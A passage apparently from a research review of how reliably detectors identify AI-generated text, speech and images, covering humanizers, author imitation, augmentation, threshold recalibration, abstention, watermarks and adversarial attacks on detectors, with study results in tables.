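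Wang and colleagues also tested detection on 92 passages written by US federal agencies. A language model had rewritten each passage in stereotypical chatbot prose, and a freely available humanizer had produced four versions of that rewrite. The human and machine texts therefore had the same content.

| Detector | AUROC, AI rewrites | AUROC, humanized | Humanized text caught, 5% false positive rate |
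|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.94 | 0.86 | 57% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.57 | 0.69 | 20% |
| RoBERTa | 0.44 | 0.66 | 20% |
| Binoculars | 0.54 | 0.65 | 8% |
| RADAR | 0.72 | 0.65 | 5% |

Jev, a general-purpose model that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a question, was asked who had produced the text. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 80% of the humanized passages but also 24% of the human originals. The test included no commercial text detector. Its AI passages were all rewrites of human prose, a kind of text that Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT also handled badly in Perrone and Romano's tests.

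### Imitating an author

A language model can also evade detectors without a separate humanizer. The research group Epoch AI tested the versions of three commercial detectors available in June 2026. Its human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words, written before 2022 by 99 established authors. The passages were split equally among blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 297 passages from a basic request and another 297 that each imitated one of these writers, whose work the model had been shown.

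| Detector | Human text flagged | Plain AI text missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% | 29% |

All three detectors caught nearly all the plain AI text but missed between one in ten and nearly one in five of the imitations. Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false alarms were on fiction. A detector with no false alarms in 495 passages could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6%, or somewhat more because each author supplied five passages.

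The figures for single models are less reliable because the samples are small. Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's scientific imitations, but that was 16 of 33 passages. Epoch AI also counted a "mixed" verdict as a miss. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's overall miss rate on imitations from 10% to 6%, and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%. The human authors in Epoch AI's test were well-known writers, whose prose may differ from students', and the test included no humanizers.

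### The University of Florida study

*Watching the detectors* (University of Florida, May 2026) describes a study in which Patrick Traynor, Seth Layton and two colleagues tested the five most popular commercial detectors. They took about 6,000 papers submitted to leading computer security conferences before ChatGPT existed, had language models write a counterpart to each, and ran both sets through the detectors. False positive rates ranged from 0.05% to 68.6%, and the share of AI text missed ranged from 0.3% to 99.6%.

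Two of the five detectors did well at first, but their reliability fell sharply when the researchers made a small change to the vocabulary the models used. The researchers call the detectors "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts". Traynor argues that no one should use them to judge individual academics, whose careers are at stake. He also says the tools can't support claims about how much of the scientific literature is AI-written.

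The university's announcement doesn't name the detectors or quote any response from their makers. Six months earlier, Pangram (2025) had argued that independent tests supported its accuracy figures. It cited a University of Chicago study, summarised in the Becker Friedman Institute's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), in which Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested four detectors on 1,992 passages in six everyday genres. Pangram made almost no errors on medium and long passages. It also held up against a humanizer called StealthGPT, while GPTZero missed about half of the humanized text, according to Tech & Learning's *Some AI Detection Tools Work Well, Others Fail, Says New Research*. These results don't refute the Florida study, which used longer, more technical documents and a different kind of evasion.

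### Why the studies differ

GPTZero appears in four of the studies, which makes the differences easier to see.

| Study | Human text flagged | Plain AI text missed | Disguised AI text missed | Disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masrour and colleagues, student essays | 1.5% | 4% | 65% | Humanizers |
| Chicago, everyday genres | – | – | About 50% | StealthGPT |
| Karr and colleagues, abstracts from 2013–2015 | 0% | 16% | 96% | Undetectable AI |
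| Epoch AI, three genres | 0% | 1% | 11% | Imitation |

Much of the spread comes from how the text was disguised, but the same product can also give opposite results. Undetectable AI got over 95% of abstracts past both detectors in the Notre Dame study. On the October leaderboard it was the least successful of the 11 tools. Seven detectors gave its texts an average probability of 0.13 of being human, compared with 0.96 for the best tool. The texts, the detectors and perhaps the humanizer's settings differed, and detector makers may have retrained their products between the two tests. A miss rate therefore needs a date and a version number, and it may soon be out of date.

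Changing the threshold helps some detectors much more than others. In Masrour and colleagues' test, GPTZero caught 34.5% of humanized essays at its normal threshold and 60% at a threshold that allowed it to wrongly flag 5% of human essays. In the Notre Dame study, lowering Pangram's threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 on recent abstracts only reduced the share of AI versions it missed from 13.5% to 10.5%. Humanized versions scored 0.03 or 0.04 on average, so no sensible threshold would have helped.

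Accuracy also depends on the type and length of the text. Epoch AI's detectors missed far more imitations in scientific writing than in fiction, and the Florida and Notre Dame studies used only academic prose. Chicago Booth's *Digital inkpot* reports that all three commercial detectors in the Chicago study lost accuracy on passages under 50 words.

False positive rates are the hardest to compare, because researchers can rarely be sure that a person wrote a recent text. Pangram flagged 14.9% of the abstracts from 2023–2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Pangram's rate ranged from 2.1% in chemistry to 26.6% in theology. Karr and colleagues contrast these figures with the makers' claims of false positive rates under 1%. The contrast is weak because, as they acknowledge, some of those abstracts were probably written with AI help. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 older abstracts, which fits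 the makers' claims.

Less accurate detectors hurt the reputation of the whole group. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on human academic writing and found false positive rates from 0% to 100%. Professional editing of the same manuscripts raised the scores of some detectors and lowered those of others. Schnell describes a well-known 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of essays by non-native English speakers, but warns that the result may not apply to current systems. A range like Florida's describes the products on sale as a group and gives little information about any one of them.

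### Judging one document

Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reports that editors are turning to detectors to screen submissions, while writers who say they were falsely accused can't tell what triggered the result. In the Notre Dame figures, Pangram and GPTZero judged nearly all the humanized abstracts to be human-written, so a verdict of "human" from either detector means little if the writer may have used a humanizer.

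A verdict of "AI" from Pangram is strong evidence that a model changed the wording, but poor evidence of how much the model contributed. Pangram flagged none of the 306 original older abstracts, 64.4% of the versions Gemini had rewritten, and 97.4% of the abstracts it had written from scratch. A flag is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely for a fully generated abstract as for a rewritten one. For GPTZero the ratio is about 2.2. If a teacher initially thinks full generation and rewriting are equally likely, a Pangram flag raises the chance of full generation to about 60%. The chance would be much lower in a class where students often use AI to polish their work but rarely to write all of it.

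The test is a little unfair to the detectors, because Gemini did more than correct grammar. Pangram and GPTZero also now offer intermediate verdicts such as "lightly AI-assisted", which Karr and colleagues did not assess. But *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) likewise found that detectors labelled some AI-polished reviews as AI-generated. Under a rule that allows polishing, honest students who polish their own work are more likely to be flagged than students who generate the whole text and humanize it.

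Schnell points out that a detector's percentage is also ambiguous, since "98% AI-generated" could mean the probability that a model wrote the text or the share of the text that looks machine-written. *No One Has Run the AI Studies* (Saunders, 2026) describes two professors whose scores became public in August 2026. The economist Ricardo Hausmann had used AI to shorten an essay for the *Financial Times*, and Pangram scored it above 70%. The mathematician Zvezdelina Stankova had used AI to edit an op-ed for the *San Francisco Standard*, which scored 33%. The scores could not have shown that only Hausmann had broken his newspaper's rules, because that depended on what each newspaper allowed.

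ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* reports that Turnitin, whose detector many schools use, advises against using it to accuse students. A teacher can instead ask to see drafts and have the student explain the argument. The October humanizers often got names, figures and quotations wrong, so an editor can check these against their sources and reject an article that misquotes someone, whether a person or a model wrote it.

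## Which defences restore accuracy?

When processing leaves the evidence in a file but makes it unfamiliar to the detector, more varied training can help. Processing can also shift the detector's scores, and a new threshold may correct for that. If processing has destroyed the evidence, only a signal added beforehand can help.

### Training on degraded copies

Augmentation was standard in speaker recognition before detector developers adopted it. Ali, Subramani and Malik (2024), in *Augmentation through Laundering Attacks for Audio Spoof Detection*, tried it on ASVspoof 5 with the AASIST detector. They took a tenth of the contest's training files and made nine degraded copies of each: five with different background noises, and one each with reverberation, MP3 compression, resampling and low-pass filtering. The filter probably had little effect, because it removed only sound above 8 kHz, which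 the recordings don't contain.

The detector's EER was 25.3%, compared with 29.1% for the organisers' AASIST baseline. The researchers did not train a version without the copies, so the 3.8-point gap is only a rough estimate of the gain from using them.

| Test condition | EER |
|---|---|
| No compression | 16.9% |
| MP3 | 18.0% |
| Five other conditions | 21.2–23.7% |
| EnCodec | 27.1% |
| MP3, then EnCodec | 27.7% |
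| Three codecs sampled at 8 kHz | 28.8–32.5% |

The detector did nearly as well on MP3 speech, which was in its training data, as on uncompressed speech. It did worst on 8 kHz speech, possibly because only about 4,600 of its roughly 346,000 training files had that sampling rate.

*Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (Lopez, Stemmer and Cordourier Maruri, 2025) compared several kinds of augmentation on a stronger detector built on the pretrained encoder wav2vec 2.0. One of them, RawBoost, needs no recorded noise. It passes speech through random filters, adds distortion similar to a loudspeaker's, and inserts short bursts of noise whose size depends on the speech at that moment. The table gives EERs for detectors trained on the 2019 ASVspoof speech.

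| Added in training | 2019, clean | 2021, telephone | 2021, media files | In-the-Wild | ASVspoof 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95% | 3.42% | 2.23% | 5.78% | 10.90% |
| White noise | 0.58% | 3.37% | 1.88% | 6.57% | 10.65% |
| RawBoost | 0.31% | 2.46% | 1.84% | 4.29% | 11.87% |
| RawBoost and vocoded speech | 0.28% | 3.72% | 0.92% | 2.12% | 19.26% |

Augmentation improved the results on clean speech here. The researchers had left some of the training audio undegraded so that augmentation would not worsen those results. But none of these methods helped much on ASVspoof 5, and the last one nearly doubled the error there.

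To find out why, Lopez and colleagues looked at the errors of the detector in the last row. It identified almost all the fakes, whatever the attack, and most of its mistakes were on real speech. The organisers of ASVspoof 5 compressed only the test set, some of it severely. The vocoded speech may have added to the mistakes on real speech. It consisted of 100,000 files, about 90% of them synthetic, made with 28 vocoders. Abdullah and colleagues found that detectors trained on rebuilt speech labelled synthetic also tend to flag real speech compressed by a neural codec.

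The obvious remedy was to train on compressed speech. Lopez and colleagues trained new versions on ASVspoof 5's training files and added compression with EnCodec, the hardest codec in the contest.

| Added in training | EER on ASVspoof 5 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.68% |
| EnCodec | 7.58% |
| White noise, room responses and RawBoost | 3.57% |
| The same, plus resampling to 8 kHz and back | 4.98% |

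EnCodec made almost no difference, while the mixture of noise, room responses and RawBoost halved the error and beat the contest's best single system, which had an EER of 5.56%. One likely reason is that random noise and filters expose the detector to many kinds of damage, rather than the one kind a single codec produces. Lopez and colleagues think resampling was redundant because their detector already filtered out most sound outside the telephone band. Redundancy doesn't explain why resampling made results worse, so some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs.

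Other codecs can be more useful in training. When Abdullah and colleagues trained on copies from the neural codec BigCodec, the average EER on coded speech fell from 41.9% to 30.4% on Fake-or-Real and from 23.5% to 19.2% on In-the-Wild. Copies from DAC, which did much less damage to begin with, lowered the In-the-Wild average only to 22.8%. BigCodec training also halved the error on Fake-or-Real speech compressed with ordinary codecs at 12 kilobits per second, from 35.8% to 17.7%, but raised the error on the original In-the-Wild files from 8.3% to 9.3%.

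Room responses also help against replay, as Müller and colleagues found, but only partly.

Changing the training task, as well as the training images, can improve image detectors. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) adds a task based on the image's frequency spectrum. With it, balanced accuracy on GenImage fell only from 98.6% at JPEG quality 100 to 96.2% at quality 60, and was 97.3% on images shrunk to half size. Such gains can disappear under heavier compression. Haque and colleagues' training method improved one detector by 18.55% at quality 95 but failed on it at quality 50. Large pretrained image encoders have held up better than most specialised detectors.

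### Broader data and combined detectors

The winner of the SAFE contest trained on nine speech datasets, more than any other team whose data Trapeznikov and colleagues list. It combined three networks trained on the same data but with different designs or spectrogram types. The organisers treat the link between varied data and good results as anecdotal, since the teams differed in many other ways.

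*Multilingual Dataset Integration Strategies for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Ali, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) reports the balanced accuracy of each successive version of a University of Michigan team's detector on the three SAFE tasks.

| Version | Unprocessed | Processed | Laundered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, 2019 ASVspoof data only | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| WavLM encoder, five collections, 4-second clips | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
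| The same with 12-second clips | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| WavLM encoder, 200,000 clips in nine languages | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| MAE-AST encoder, same data as the row above | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The second version changed both the encoder and the data, so its gain can't be credited to either alone. The third changed only clip length, which raised accuracy on processed speech from 0.59 to 0.77.

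None of the WavLM versions did better than guessing on laundered speech. The team used the MAE-AST encoder for that task, although it was much less accurate on unprocessed speech. This was workable only because the contest announced which files were laundered. Added noise also remained a problem. The best WavLM version scored 0.52 on noisy fakes, even though the team had used RawBoost throughout.

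The team came second on the public leaderboard and third on the private one. The organisers' final figures for the team were 0.75, 0.77 and 0.61. The first two are lower than the team's own figures, probably because the private test included generators and recordings that the public part lacked.

Adding training data can also reduce accuracy. Lopez and colleagues trained a model only on ASVspoof 5 speech, with resampling among the augmentations, and it had an EER of 5.0% on ASVspoof 5. Adding the 2019 data and their vocoded speech raised the EER to 10.2%. They then trained another model on the other data, also using the output of a model trained on ASVspoof 5 alone as a guide. This model had an EER of 4.5% on ASVspoof 5 and averaged 2.6% over twelve test sets, compared with 3.3% for the model trained on everything at once.

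### Resetting the threshold

Training cannot prepare a detector for every channel, so an operator may prefer to correct the detector's scores without retraining it. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, tested how well this works without labelled examples from the new source. Their detector, an XLS-R encoder with AASIST, had an EER of 0.21% on the ASVspoof 2019 speech. With the threshold from that test, it wrongly flagged 78.7% of the real recordings in In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake speech from the internet. Its EER there was 11.2%, so a much better threshold existed.

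They then tried seven corrections, including three that only rescale or shift the scores and so cannot change the EER. The most effective correction treats the quarter of files with the most genuine-looking scores as real and the quarter with the most synthetic-looking scores as fake, then fits a new scale and threshold to those guessed labels.

| | In-the-Wild: real flagged | In-the-Wild: fakes missed | 2021 media files: real flagged | 2021 media files: fakes missed |
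|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.7% | 0.3% | 33.9% | 0.2% |
| Threshold fitted to guessed labels | 47.3% | 1.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Scores compared with those of real 2019 speech | 76.1% | 1.2% | 35.8% | 0.4% |

The fitted threshold helped on In-the-Wild, where 63% of the files are real, but failed completely on the 2021 media files, where 96% are synthetic. Only 4 out of 100 such files are real, so the 25 most genuine-looking must include at least 21 fakes. The method labels those fakes real and fits the threshold to the wrong labels.

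Zhou and Wang also tried a method related to T-norm, a correction from speaker recognition that compares a score with a reference group. When they used the unlabelled test files as the group, the EER rose from 11.2% to 60.2%. In speaker recognition, everyone in the reference group is known to be an impostor, but the test files mixed real and fake speech. Using real 2019 recordings as the group did no harm but changed the results very little.

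An operator who knows the codec could set a separate threshold for each one, and results in *When Normality Shifts* (2026) suggest how much this might help. The paper's detector measures how far a recording lies from typical real speech, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of real recordings. On the 2021 media files, it flagged 20.2% of real recordings overall, including 18.5% of high-quality Ogg files, 23.8% of low-bitrate MP3 files and 25.3% of files converted to MP3 and then M4A. Even the lowest rate is far above 1%, so most of the increase probably comes from unfamiliar recordings rather than differences between codecs.

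The operator could bring the false positive rate back to 1% by recalibrating on real recordings from the same source, compressed in the same way. But at that rate this detector catches only 1.5% of the fakes, and the paper's supervised detector, trained on both real and synthetic speech, catches only 16%.

Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, keep an image detector fixed and add one number to all its scores. They use a small labelled sample from the new source to estimate each class's score distribution, then choose the number that gives the fewest errors. They also have a version for unlabelled samples. Their justification assumes that scores for fakes have all shifted by about the same amount and that real images have hardly changed. The second assumption suits a new generator better than a new codec,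 since a codec such as JPEG AI changes real photographs too.

Calibration on a small sample doesn't always help. Lopez and colleagues found that calibrating on about 1,000 files from the 2021 telephone data sometimes improved their models' decisions, but it didn't help their best model. They also tried a method from a leading ASVspoof 5 entry that adjusts each score for the recording's quality and length. This was the closest of these tests to per-channel calibration, and it made their detector generalise less well.

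### Declining to give a verdict

An operator can also leave the hardest files undecided, as Pindrop's software does for scores between 40 and 60. Suppose a codec moves the invented detector's average score from 0 to 1 for real speech and from 4 to 3 for synthetic speech. With a threshold of 2, the detector misclassifies about 16% of the files. If it gives no verdict for scores between 1 and 3, it judges only 52% of the files but misclassifies about 4% of those.

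This works because the codec pushed scores towards the middle. The earlier codec A moved real speech to an average score of 3.5, and the same rule would still flag 69% of it, because the rule can't identify errors that the detector makes with high confidence.

Some researchers measure uncertainty separately from the score. *FADEL* (Kang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a speech detector that estimates how much evidence it has for each class. A file with strong evidence for both classes and a file with no evidence for either can both have a 50% chance of being fake, but only the second is unlike anything in training. Across generators, average uncertainty rose and fell with the equal error rate (EER), which suggests that uncertainty could identify unfamiliar sources, though not necessarily the individual files the detector gets wrong.

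*The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) cites a comparison of 95 detectors in which ordinary confidence scores were a poor guide to whether a verdict was correct, and argues that calibration can be trusted only where the detector is already accurate.

A detector that declines to judge some images also loses some correct answers. *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025) sets its rejection rule on images from Stable Diffusion and applies it to other generators. The rule rejects some synthetic images that were correctly identified, which the paper accepts in order to let fewer fakes through. *Attack-Aware Deepfake Detection under Counter-Forensic Manipulations* (2025) found that abstaining made almost no difference, but its detector already made very few errors. A single threshold gave at least 99% accuracy on every kind of processing, including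 JPEG. However, the test had only about 240 images for each kind, and the researchers chose the threshold to maximise accuracy on those same results.

Files without a verdict usually go to a person, who has time to check only some of them. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (Bernardino and Aparicio, 2026) compared two ways of using several detectors to choose which files to send, in simulations where reviewers could check 10% of them. Sending the files whose average score was closest to 50% caught 13 to 65 percentage points more of the errors than sending the files on which the detectors disagreed.

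For example, suppose three detectors each give a file a 50% chance of being fake. They agree, but their verdict is no better than a guess. If they give another file 99%, 99% and 60%, they disagree, but their average of 86% is much more likely to be right. The simulation used invented scores and no trained detectors. It also assumed that the detectors' errors were independent apart from one shared source of doubt, but a codec could push all the detectors in the same wrong direction.

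A reviewer could instead set files aside based on measurable properties, such as a short duration, heavy noise or a missing upper frequency band. Lopez and colleagues found that errors generally fell as recordings became longer and cleaner. Such a rule does not depend on the detector's confidence, which may be wrong for these files.

### Watermarks and signed records

In sound and images, a watermark is usually a faint pattern that one network adds and another detects, and developers can train both networks with compression applied between them. Designers can choose where to put a watermark, unlike an accidental artifact, and can place it below 3.4 kHz, for instance, where a phone line will carry it. But it must be too faint for people to notice, so the rounding in lossy codecs can remove it.

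A simple text watermark uses a secret key to mark half the vocabulary, and the language model slightly favours the marked words. For example, 70% of the model's words might be marked, compared with 50% of a person's.

| Text | Marked words | Expected from a person | Standard deviations above expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words, untouched | 140 | 100 | 5.7 |
| 200 words, 60% replaced by a paraphraser | 116 | 100 | 2.3 |
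| 800 words, 60% replaced by a paraphraser | 464 | 400 | 4.5 |

At a 1% false positive rate, the detection threshold is about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean for unwatermarked text, so a detector would miss the short paraphrased text about half the time and almost always catch the longer one. Watermarks thus have the same limits as other evidence, but the initial difference between the two classes is much larger.

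A signed provenance record is attached to a file and lists the device or program that made it and the edits that followed. The maker adds a cryptographic signature tied to the file's contents, so anyone can check whether somebody has altered the file since. Ordinary processing such as recompression, a screenshot or a re-recording can remove the record, and a copy without it can't be checked this way. Such records are most useful for proving that an original is real.

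Both methods depend on cooperation. Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, point out that everyone involved has to adopt the same standard, and that a forger can use a private generator or strip the watermark or record. The absence of a watermark or record is therefore weak evidence that a file is real. The evidence-preserving codec of Kim and colleagues also depends on cooperation.

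### When an opponent responds

The tests so far mostly used processing that didn't change in response to the defence. How much a determined opponent can do depends on what they know:

- **Nothing about the detector.** The opponent applies compression, noise or re-recording and cannot check whether it worked.
- **Similar detectors.** The opponent tunes the processing against programs they have, expecting the effect to carry over to the one they want to evade. The SAFE organisers chose their laundering methods in roughly this way.
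- **Access to the detector's answers.** The opponent submits files and adjusts them according to the results, as anyone can with a public website.
- **The whole program.** The opponent can calculate which changes will move the score most. Researchers call this white-box knowledge. Having only similar detectors or the target's answers is black-box knowledge.

Mavali and colleagues tested four image detectors against black-box attacks that changed the images only slightly. The detectors' average AUROC was 0.875 on clean images and 0.666 after heavy ordinary degradation. The strongest attack, tuned on similar detectors, cut the average to almost 0, meaning the detectors almost always scored real images as more likely to be AI-made than actual AI-made ones. Heavily degrading the attacked images weakened the attack, but the AUROC rose only to 0.282. On 200 images, the commercial detector Hive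 fell from 0.989 to 0.766, and Hive's staff confirmed the result. Attacks that relied on the target detector's answers did the least damage, which Mavali and colleagues attribute partly to allowing few queries.

Speech and text detectors are both vulnerable to attacks tuned to evade them. In the 2024 study by Ali and colleagues, the equal error rate for one speech generator rose from 14.9% to 30.2% when the contest organisers added a filter tuned against detectors, and to 41.2% when they added a second tuned step. Text detectors also failed against the paraphraser trained to evade them, although DAMAGE withstood the one humanizer built to beat it. Paraphrasing every document before scoring it did not restore accuracy.

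Hardening a detector can restore some of its accuracy. Mavali and colleagues replaced the encoder in one image detector with a version of CLIP trained to give stable output when someone makes small, deliberate changes to the input. They tested two strengths of this training.

| Encoder | AUROC, clean | AUROC, strongest attack | Fakes caught at a 5% false positive rate, clean | Fakes caught at a 5% false positive rate, strongest attack |
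|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0.914 | 0.001 | 66% | 0% |
| Hardened, weaker setting | 0.883 | 0.605 | 62% | 17% |
| Hardened, stronger setting | 0.844 | 0.722 | 54% | 30% |

The stronger setting recovers most of the AUROC, but it still detects fewer than a third of the altered fakes and loses 12 points on clean images. The paper's summary gives the recovered AUROC as 0.757, slightly higher than the figure in its table. The attacker in this test tuned the changes on other detectors, so one who studied the hardened detector might be more effective.

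Newer speech detectors appear to have recovered much more. The detector built by Farhadipour and colleagues had its highest error, 7.7%, on an ordinary text-to-speech system, so its error on the tuned attacks in ASVspoof 5 was no higher. But those attacks date from 2024, and the organisers aimed them at older detectors. The results show that newer detectors resist old attacks, and provide little evidence about attacks tuned on the newer detectors.

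*Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) argues that such gains will keep wearing off. New generators, channels and attacks appear faster than developers can collect examples of them, a shortfall the paper calls coverage debt. More training data can reduce the error from this shortfall, but not the error from real and synthetic speech becoming alike. The SAFE results, where even the winner's first submission was close to guessing, fit the claim about coverage debt. The other claim depends on how quickly real and synthetic speech converge, and the best detectors' low error rates on ASVspoof 5 suggest that the two hadn't converged for the generators of 2024.
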